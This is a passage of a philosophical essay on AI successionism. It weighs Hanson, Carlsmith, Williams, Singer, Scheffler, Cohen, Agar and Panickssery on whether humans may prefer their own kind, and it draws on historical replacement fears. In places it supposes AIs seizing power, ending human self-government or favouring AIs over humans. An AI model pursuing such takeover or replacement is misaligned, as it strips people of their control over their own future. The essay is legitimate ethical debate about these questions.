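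Even so, repugnance is open to doubt here because no human has ever experienced being replaced by machines. Disgust at rotten meat is a good guide because countless animals that ate it fell ill, but neither evolution nor tradition can have fitted our reactions to replacement in the same way. A feeling about replacement can be based only on experience of something similar, such as predators, invaders or usurpers, and its value depends on how close the resemblance is.

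### Hanson's charge and Carlsmith's reply

Robin Hanson thinks the resemblance is misleading. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, by which he means uniting against a group and refusing to trade or negotiate with it as they do with each other. He thinks people do this when they expect a conflict or see a chance to dominate, but that the last few centuries show they usually do better by trading with their enemies.

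In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson attributes the reaction to a rule of thumb that makes people warier of things the more they differ from what is familiar. Hardly any of our ancestors could help descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, so people did not evolve a general fondness for distant descendants that would balance this wariness. The wariness therefore dominates when people hear that AIs may become strange and powerful, and Hanson thinks it is misplaced.

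This is a debunking argument, and its epistemic premise is only half right. Hanson admits that the rule often makes sense, because things we understand less well are harder to predict and rely on. AIs are hard to understand, so it is reasonable to be wary of what they will do. The rule is a much worse guide to whether AIs matter morally, or whether a world full of them would be worth having.

In Quillette, Hanson also notes that people used to discuss AI much more calmly, and guesses that recent advances triggered the fear by making human-level AI seem real. We would expect this change if the fear were a misfiring instinct, but also if people were responding sensibly to new evidence of danger.

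Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge in three steps.

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill, overthrow governments and take property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless.
2. Neither expectation is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

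The argument depends almost entirely on its second step, which is about what AIs and future humans will be like. Carlsmith's reply begins with a man called Bob, who differs from other people in that he likes to murder. If Bob gains power, it is reasonable to protect one's babies from him and even to try to control him. People have often mistaken harmless strangers for people like Bob, which is a reason for care, but tolerance was never meant to cover murder. Carlsmith adds that the people most worried about AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds.

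Hanson defends the second step partly on economic grounds. He notes that working adults could kill all the retired people and take their savings, but are held back less by kindness than by the law and the fear that the next such revolution might target them. He expects the same pressures to restrain AIs, and he expects companies to design AIs to fit into human roles. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An AI can fit into an office without sharing its colleagues' values, and laws that protect humans may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power.

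A reader of Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson on another ground. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a team, and AIs may not either. Another reader answers that the result might look much the same to humans unless many of the AIs are reliably on humanity's side. Prejudice commonly involves expecting all members of a group to side with each other, so Hanson has a fair point, but people can drop that assumption about AIs and still be afraid of them.

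Hanson also argues that future humans will be strange too. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and he thinks they will keep changing, mostly through processes other than reasoning. People today are glad the Greeks didn't lock in their own values for the future. Carlsmith gives this gladness no weight because any successor would feel it, even one that loved suffering. The better question is whether the Greeks would be glad after thinking it over. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

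But Hanson denies that reasoning drove most of the change. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by the present even after full reflection, and people today should expect to be horrified by the future in the same way. To Carlsmith, this seems more like a reason to steer the future than a reason to relax, though he shares some of Hanson's discomfort with steering. Causing one kind of person to exist instead of another does not brainwash anyone, but he thinks the way companies now train AIs raises a more serious worry about brainwashing.

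So the charge of othering applies to people who would fear AIs whatever the evidence about their behaviour, but not to those who would stop worrying if that evidence were reassuring.

### The record among human groups

Hanson compares the reaction to prejudice. When people in the past thought another group was taking their place, their alarm was sometimes justified and sometimes false.

In December 1830, President Andrew Jackson defended his policy of moving Native American nations west of the Mississippi. He asked what good man would prefer a forest with "a few thousand savages" to a republic of cities and farms with more than 12 million happy people. He admitted that the disappearance of a people was sad, but compared it to one generation dying to make room for the next. The modern case for replacement is similar, since it also rests on a larger total of happiness and a comparison with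 the ordinary succession of generations.

The Cherokee had already answered in July of that year, in an address to the people of the United States. They knew some people thought removal would be good for them, but they disagreed. Treaties guaranteed their land, and the country in the west was short of wood and water. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty giving up the land, largely because its leaders had decided removal was inevitable. More than 15,000 Cherokee protested the treaty, but soldiers marched the nation west in 1838, and around 4,000 died.

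The Cherokee were right to resist, even if Jackson was correct that there were twelve million happy people elsewhere, because those people's happiness did not entitle anyone to Cherokee farms. The claim that the Cherokee were bound to vanish was false, since the Cherokee Nation now has more than 450,000 citizens.

In 1751 Benjamin Franklin asked why Pennsylvania, which the English had founded, should become "a Colony of Aliens", and predicted that German settlers would never adopt English language or customs. Their descendants adopted both. In *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916), the American lawyer Madison Grant claimed that immigrants he considered inferior were displacing people of northern European stock. His ideas helped win support for the immigration quotas of 1924, which kept out many Jews trying to escape Germany in the 1930s.

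The French writer Renaud Camus gave such fears their current name in 2011 with *Le Grand Remplacement*, which falsely claimed that elites were plotting to replace Europeans with immigrants. In March 2019 a gunman who borrowed the title for his manifesto murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand.

No one could have judged which of these alarms was justified from the strength of the feeling, but an outsider could have done so by checking the facts. The Cherokee could point to treaties, Georgia's lottery for their land and eventually soldiers at the door, while Franklin could point only to neighbours who spoke German, and he had no right to English-speaking neighbours. It also matters who held power. The Cherokee faced a government that could remove them by force, whereas Franklin and Grant belonged to groups that ran the government, and the people they thought were replacing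 them were the ones who got hurt.

Applied to AI, this favours objections backed by evidence that a successor would take something specific. An AI that seized power or ended self-government would resemble Jackson. A person who merely dislikes the idea of artificial colleagues or neighbours is closer to Franklin, and if AIs turn out to have moral status, acting on that dislike could wrong them too. The comparison is limited because Franklin could have learned what his neighbours wanted by asking them, and nobody can yet be as sure of an AI's answer.

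A peaceful fading-out of humanity would differ from what happened to the Cherokee because nobody would take anything by force. It would also differ from the case of the Pennsylvania Germans, who lived alongside the English. Both groups have descendants who can see that Franklin was wrong, but if the last humans had doubts about their successors, no human would be left to find out whether those doubts were right.

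## Whether humans may prefer humans without further justification

Some people think that rejecting human replacement expresses a commitment to humanity rather than reporting a fact about impartial value, so asking whether the reaction is reliable partly misses the point. They see it as similar to a Welsh speaker's campaign to keep her village school teaching in Welsh. She can campaign without claiming that Welsh is a better language than English. If someone told her that speakers of every language feel the same way about their own, she could agree and keep campaigning.

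If humans may prefer humans without further justification, the ancestor argument loses much of its force. A Neanderthal who sided with her own people would not have been making a mistake, however well *Homo sapiens* turned out, because her loyalty did not rest on a prediction.

The question about reliability is still partly relevant, because commitments often come with beliefs that can be false. The campaigner would be wrong, for example, if she also thought that learning English makes children stupid. A commitment can also be unfair to others without resting on any false belief, and critics of human priority think that preferring humans is unfair in the same way as preferring white people.

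### Williams on the cosmic point of view

Bernard Williams responded to that charge in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture he gave at Princeton in 2002. He starts with old ideas about how much humans matter to the universe. Renaissance writers who celebrated human dignity thought humans mattered a great deal. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched but believed their fall was a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell described humans as tiny, short-lived creatures in a vast and pitiless universe, and seemed to think they hardly mattered. According to Williams, all of these writers assumed the universe has a scale of importance with humans somewhere on it.

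Williams denies that any scale of absolute importance exists. He thinks that people who find human life absurd because the universe is so big mistakenly believe that it ranks low on such a scale. People who put humans first may therefore mean only that humans are more important to them, without claiming that humans are more important in absolute terms. Williams would presumably have advised Musk to drop his claim about a precious flicker of light and say only that he likes humanity.

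If there is no cosmic scale, successionists also lose the claim that the universe would simply be better with cleverer minds in it. Williams adds that if people ranked species by how amazing their evolution was, it is not clear that humans would rank above insects.

Julian Savulescu replies, in a 2009 chapter on what humans would owe to enhanced beings, that a person can think pain is bad for whoever feels it without thinking that it matters from some cosmic point of view. He argues that the badness of pain gives people a reason to relieve it, whatever they happen to care about. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that if such reasons exist, humans might also have one to care about humanity. Savulescu would have to show that people have such a reason to relieve pain but none to care about humanity, and Grau finds no argument for this in the chapter.

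### The comparison with racism

Williams thinks that racism and the preference for humans work differently. Hardly any racists thought "he's black" was enough of a reason to refuse someone a job. They discriminated without giving reasons until somebody challenged them, and then claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. Those claims were at least relevant to the job, but they were false, and they served to keep the system going. People who favour humans openly say they believe in human rights. When they hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking what those people are like. They could point out that only humans have literature, but they rarely think they need to.

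Williams contrasts racists, who usually give further reasons for their preference, with people who favor humans, who usually don't. He admits that this difference doesn't show that favoring humans is free of prejudice. A critic could say the prejudice is so deep that people can't come up with even a bad argument for it. Savulescu objects that the difference is an accident of history, since racists could have stopped at "he's black", and defenders of humanity could have claimed that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they must work.

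That is fair to Williams, but it doesn't answer the objection. A racist employer might tell no lies about anyone's intelligence and say only that he prefers his own kind. Most people would still condemn him for turning away black applicants, because of what he does to them. They are more tolerant of the Welsh campaigner, who takes little from anybody. How much justification a preference needs seems to depend on how much it harms others.

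The popularity of the preference for humans does little to justify it. *Slandering Speciesism* argues that the preference is so widespread that people may presume it is sound until someone produces a good objection. But as Singer (2004) observes, thinkers in many times and places have also found it obvious that people have special obligations to their own race or religion. Among ethicists, only a minority, including Williams and Shelly Kagan, explicitly defend some version of speciesism, according to *Science and Speciesism*.

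Another difference Williams sees is that oppressed people can speak for themselves and animals can't. He thinks the only question about animals is how humans should treat them, but a white man who thought the same about black people would already be prejudiced. AI is weakening this contrast because chatbots can ask for a justification and argue about the answer, though nobody knows whether they feel anything. Williams foresaw a similar problem with intelligent aliens, and wrote that anyone who thought the only question was how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

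Savulescu also thinks species is an arbitrary thing to care about, since it depends only on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines people discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. Probably few of them would mind much. Grau answers that this shows only that people don't care about the biologist's definition of a human. The everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics, and the silicon people would fall under it. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau reads it as making a similar point.

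This is a good answer, but it makes it less clear who counts as human. If the silicon people count because they have been everyone's neighbours and friends, an AI that had grown up among humans might count too. A world run by such AIs might then be more like one generation succeeding another than like humans being replaced. No AI has yet grown up this way, so the possibility doesn't support handing over the world soon.

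### The aliens who mean well

Williams imagines that benevolent, reasonable and fairly good-looking aliens arrive on Earth. They have more experience than humans of running peaceful societies and have found that too much loyalty to a species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans want to collaborate and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams argues that everyone would understand the banner because people already have the idea of loyalty to their species. They seldom need to express it because no other creature on Earth could claim a rival loyalty.

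Williams then supposes that the aliens, who know human history well, decide that human prejudices can't be reformed and that things will never get better in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Collaborators who want to refuse at this point have already agreed that loyalty to humans is a prejudice, so they can't be sure that their reluctance to disappear isn't another one. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

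The aliens' first proposal resembles the handover to a kindly AI that worries Teslo. Their second resembles Shiller's case for artificial replacement, although Shiller rules out force.

Singer replied to Williams in 2009 that he would be on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were so, he thinks people should overcome the instinct to stand by their species, just as they should with their tribe. Savulescu is less definite. He writes that people might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line, but that self-interest could justify fighting back. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally right.

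Singer's answer is consistent, and he identifies a weakness in Williams's question. A slave owner could have asked a neighbour who favoured abolition which side he was on, and the neighbour would have been right to be unmoved. But Williams and Singer both overlook an easier way to refuse the aliens. A person can believe that a moral principle that applies to every rational being forbids killing people who have done nothing wrong. Human and alien children could both appeal to this principle if the other species threatened them. Loyalty to the species is needed to justify refusing only when nobody's rights are at stake, as in the peaceful fading-out.

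Williams expects utilitarians to side with the collaborators. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a forum post, supports this by arguing that a consistent utilitarian who cares about the long-term future should have no inherent preference for a human future over an AI one. The post still says that human extinction would be terrible for the people involved.

Many utilitarians model their impartiality on an ideal observer, who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Williams thinks that being this observer for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by an awareness of all that suffering would destroy the planet if they could. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would know about all the happiness too. Grau doubts that this would be much consolation, and compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*,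 who would not agree to torture one child to make everyone happy.

Singer and Savulescu seem to be right. A doctor couldn't bear to feel all the pain in her hospital, but she can still judge which patient to treat first. Williams's nightmare shows that people can't live with the observer's knowledge. That is a good reason not to expect them to care equally about everyone, but it doesn't show that the observer's judgement would be wrong.

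### Scheffler on the people who come after us

Williams argues that people may prefer humans, but he says less about why this preference might be sensible. Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) suggests that one reason is that people's projects depend on others living after them. Scheffler first imagines a catastrophe that destroys the Earth thirty days after one's own death. He then considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where humans have become infertile. Nobody there dies early, yet he still expects widespread apathy and despair. By contrast, people live quite calmly knowing that everyone now alive will die. In this respect, the existence of strangers not yet born seems to matter more to people than their own survival.

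If Scheffler is right, a peaceful, gradual extinction might be worse for the last generations than Shiller supposes. They would be comfortable, but they might find little worth doing.

Non-human successors could carry on some of the things people care about, but not necessarily others. They could finish a mathematician's proof, but cancer research would lose its point if they had no cells. A novelist would want somebody to enjoy the book, so it would matter whether the successors were conscious. Scott Alexander discusses that question in Astral Codex Ten and refers to Peter Watts's *Blindsight*, a novel about intelligent aliens without consciousness. Such beings could preserve human books but would not enjoy reading them.

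Religions and customs would be even harder to hand over. A conscious machine might study Passover with great interest, but many Jews would want to know whether anyone still kept the festival. Successors who kept it sincerely might satisfy some of them. Others would object that the festival commemorates what happened to their ancestors, and that the machines are not descended from those ancestors.

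A serious objection to Scheffler is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. In the film *Annie Hall*, which Scheffler discusses, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Most people find this funny. If the end of humanity in the distant future doesn't make homework pointless, it is not obvious why its end in a hundred years should. In a reply published with Scheffler's lectures, the philosopher Susan Wolf suggests that people might recover from the shock and still find it worthwhile to care for one another. Scheffler may be right about how people would react at first, but if their despair would pass, or would be a mistake, it is a weaker reason for keeping humanity going.

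### Cohen on keeping what already exists

In his posthumous 2011 defence of existing value, G. A. Cohen explained why someone might turn down an improvement. He distinguished between preserving the amount of value in the world and preserving the valuable things in it. Someone who cared only about the amount would destroy a good painting whenever this made room for a slightly better one. Cohen thought such a person valued only the value in the painting, not the painting itself. He also thought people can value a thing because of its place in their own lives, as he valued an eraser he had used for decades.

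Cohen's view doesn't apply straightforwardly to humanity, because he was defending things that already exist and the humans of the year 2300 don't. His defender can answer that humanity itself already exists and, like an Oxford college, lasts while its members come and go.

The greater difficulty is that successionists promise an enormous improvement. Cohen did not think that people should keep existing things regardless of how much better the replacements would be. If the resources that support one human could support a thousand happy machines, a reason that outweighs only modest improvements may not be enough. But as with Shiller's argument, the choice arises only if the successors need the Earth. Cohen's argument is therefore a decent reason to refuse an exchange, but it gives humans no claim to the rest of the galaxy.

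### Agar on values that belong to a species

Nicholas Agar is mainly concerned with transformation. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he opposed radical enhancement, the improvement of people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He argued that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not another. A posthuman's life might be excellent for the posthuman, but this would not give a human a reason to become one, and the change might destroy much of what she rightly values. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, for example, the alien duplicates that replace people are calm and contented and recommend the change to everyone else, but few viewers are tempted.

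Growing up is a problem for this argument because it also changes what people value. A six-year-old can't see the point of romance and would be sorry to hear that she will stop playing with her dolls. Yet growing up is good for her, and she would be wise to give some weight to what adults tell her about it. Agar could answer that growing up is part of a normal human life and becoming posthuman is not. But his opponents deny that people should confine themselves to a normal human life, so he would be assuming part of what he is trying to prove.

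*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* finds that the arguments of Williams and Cohen don't seriously challenge many forms of enhancement, and it looks for a better account of what partiality for humanity might involve. It concludes that even if that account is defensible, such partiality can at most set limits on enhancement. A person could therefore be loyal to humanity and still welcome a cure for ageing.

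### Panickssery on preferring one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery defends her loyalty to humanity without much theory. Successionists often ask her why value should require biological humans. She agrees that such a definition of value would be hard to justify, but thinks the question misses the point because she simply prefers her own kind. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she doesn't want anyone to do this to humanity. In the comments she adds that it would be odd to tell strangers to prefer her family to their own, but she expects them to agree that people should have the right to prefer their own families, and to want the species to continue.

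She describes her preference as hardwired by biology, and some readers objected. One said they had an equally hardwired preference for hurting opponents and worked hard to suppress it. A defender replied that vindictiveness undermines people's other aims, whereas they can keep a preference for their own kind without giving up much else. The critic answered that this preference also conflicts with other aims, such as wanting more happiness and more kinds of mind in the world.

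The critic has the stronger argument here. Children's fairly weak preference for humans is also a reason to doubt that the preference is hardwired. But Panickssery doesn't need it to be hardwired, only for many people to still have it after thinking about it, wherever it came from.

Other readers wanted to know what she means by her own kind. One asked whether it would be all right if her grandchildren adopted a genetically distant human, or a sociable alien. The reader suggested that anyone content to be replaced by their grandchildren is already a successionist in a sense, and is "merely talking price". A defender of Panickssery mocked this argument by using the same reasoning to conclude that anyone who is harsh to evil people is in favour of bad things. The mockery is deserved, since a distinction can be real even if it has borderline cases. But the defender's own examples of "my kind"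 were friends, loved ones and those who love a certain sort of Enlightenment morality, which could include an AI and would exclude many humans.

Panickssery herself cares more about descent. She accepts very gradual change in which each generation comes from the one before and endorses it. She thinks she might even edit herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant if she could reflect on and approve each step. But sometimes people approve of a change only after it has happened. One reader changed between 2010 and 2025 in ways that the younger self found horrifying and resisted for months, but that the older self fully endorses. Such late approval is no more informative than a successor's approval of its own arrival.

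Some opponents of successionism treat it as an ideology that spreads by easing people's distress about AI, as *The Memetics of AI Successionism* does. This doesn't help much if taking sides needs no justification, because a successionist could then say that he just prefers machines. Exposing his motives wouldn't refute him, just as calling Panickssery's preference hardwired doesn't refute her.

A better objection to such a successionist is that other people would bear the consequences of his preference. He can choose to have no children, but if he helps build a successor to humanity, he is deciding for everyone else's children too. One of Panickssery's readers similarly argues that people who ask others to sacrifice their children's future for an abstract greater good must meet an overwhelming burden of proof.

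### What partiality permits

Parents may feed their own child before a neighbour's, but they may not hurt the neighbour's child. Partiality towards humans has the same limit. It can justify people refusing to build a successor or defending themselves against one, but not tormenting machines that can suffer. Williams thought that critics of speciesism often have a point about how people treat animals, and Grau finds the moral case against factory farming "utterly convincing". According to *Slandering Speciesism*, people have thought that being human is enough for full moral status, but nobody has thought it necessary; *Star Wars* audiences, for example, have little trouble accepting the aliens in its cantina as equals.

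A successor could claim the same permission to favour its own kind, and many people think every species should do so. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner, who held that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also in the right to strike it down. This view is reasonable about tigers, but it gives the weaker side nothing to appeal to, and humans would be weaker than a superintelligence. People who rely on partiality to defend humanity therefore have a strong interest in not building AIs that are partial to AIs. They also have a reason to want rules that protect whichever side is weaker.

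If humans and successors can't agree on how to live together, they might live apart. Williams suggests a non-aggression pact with aliens who are too different from humans to live with. One of Panickssery's readers proposes dividing space, much as Bentham's Bulldog does, and puts the border a billion light years away. Another reader objects that people with ordinary values don't want to risk everything they care about for someone else's small chance of utopia.

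Living apart would also not settle how each side should treat the minds in its own territory. A commenter on the same post points out that filling one part of the universe with vegans would not make up for filling another with factory farms. Likewise, leaving the rest of the galaxy to machines would not excuse humans who mistreated conscious machines in their own region.

A preference for humans can justify more before a successor exists than after. One of Panickssery's readers argues that AIs nobody has built have no preferences, so people wrong no one by not building them. Another disagrees, because beings who are glad to exist would appreciate having been created. Agar makes an argument related to the first reader's about beings with a higher moral status than humans. Their needs would take precedence over human needs, but nobody has a duty to create them, so people can avoid having to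 meet those needs by not creating them. Even if Agar is right, his advice is useful only before such beings exist. Once conscious AIs exist and want to go on existing, switching them off so that human needs still come first would be much harder to defend than never having built them.
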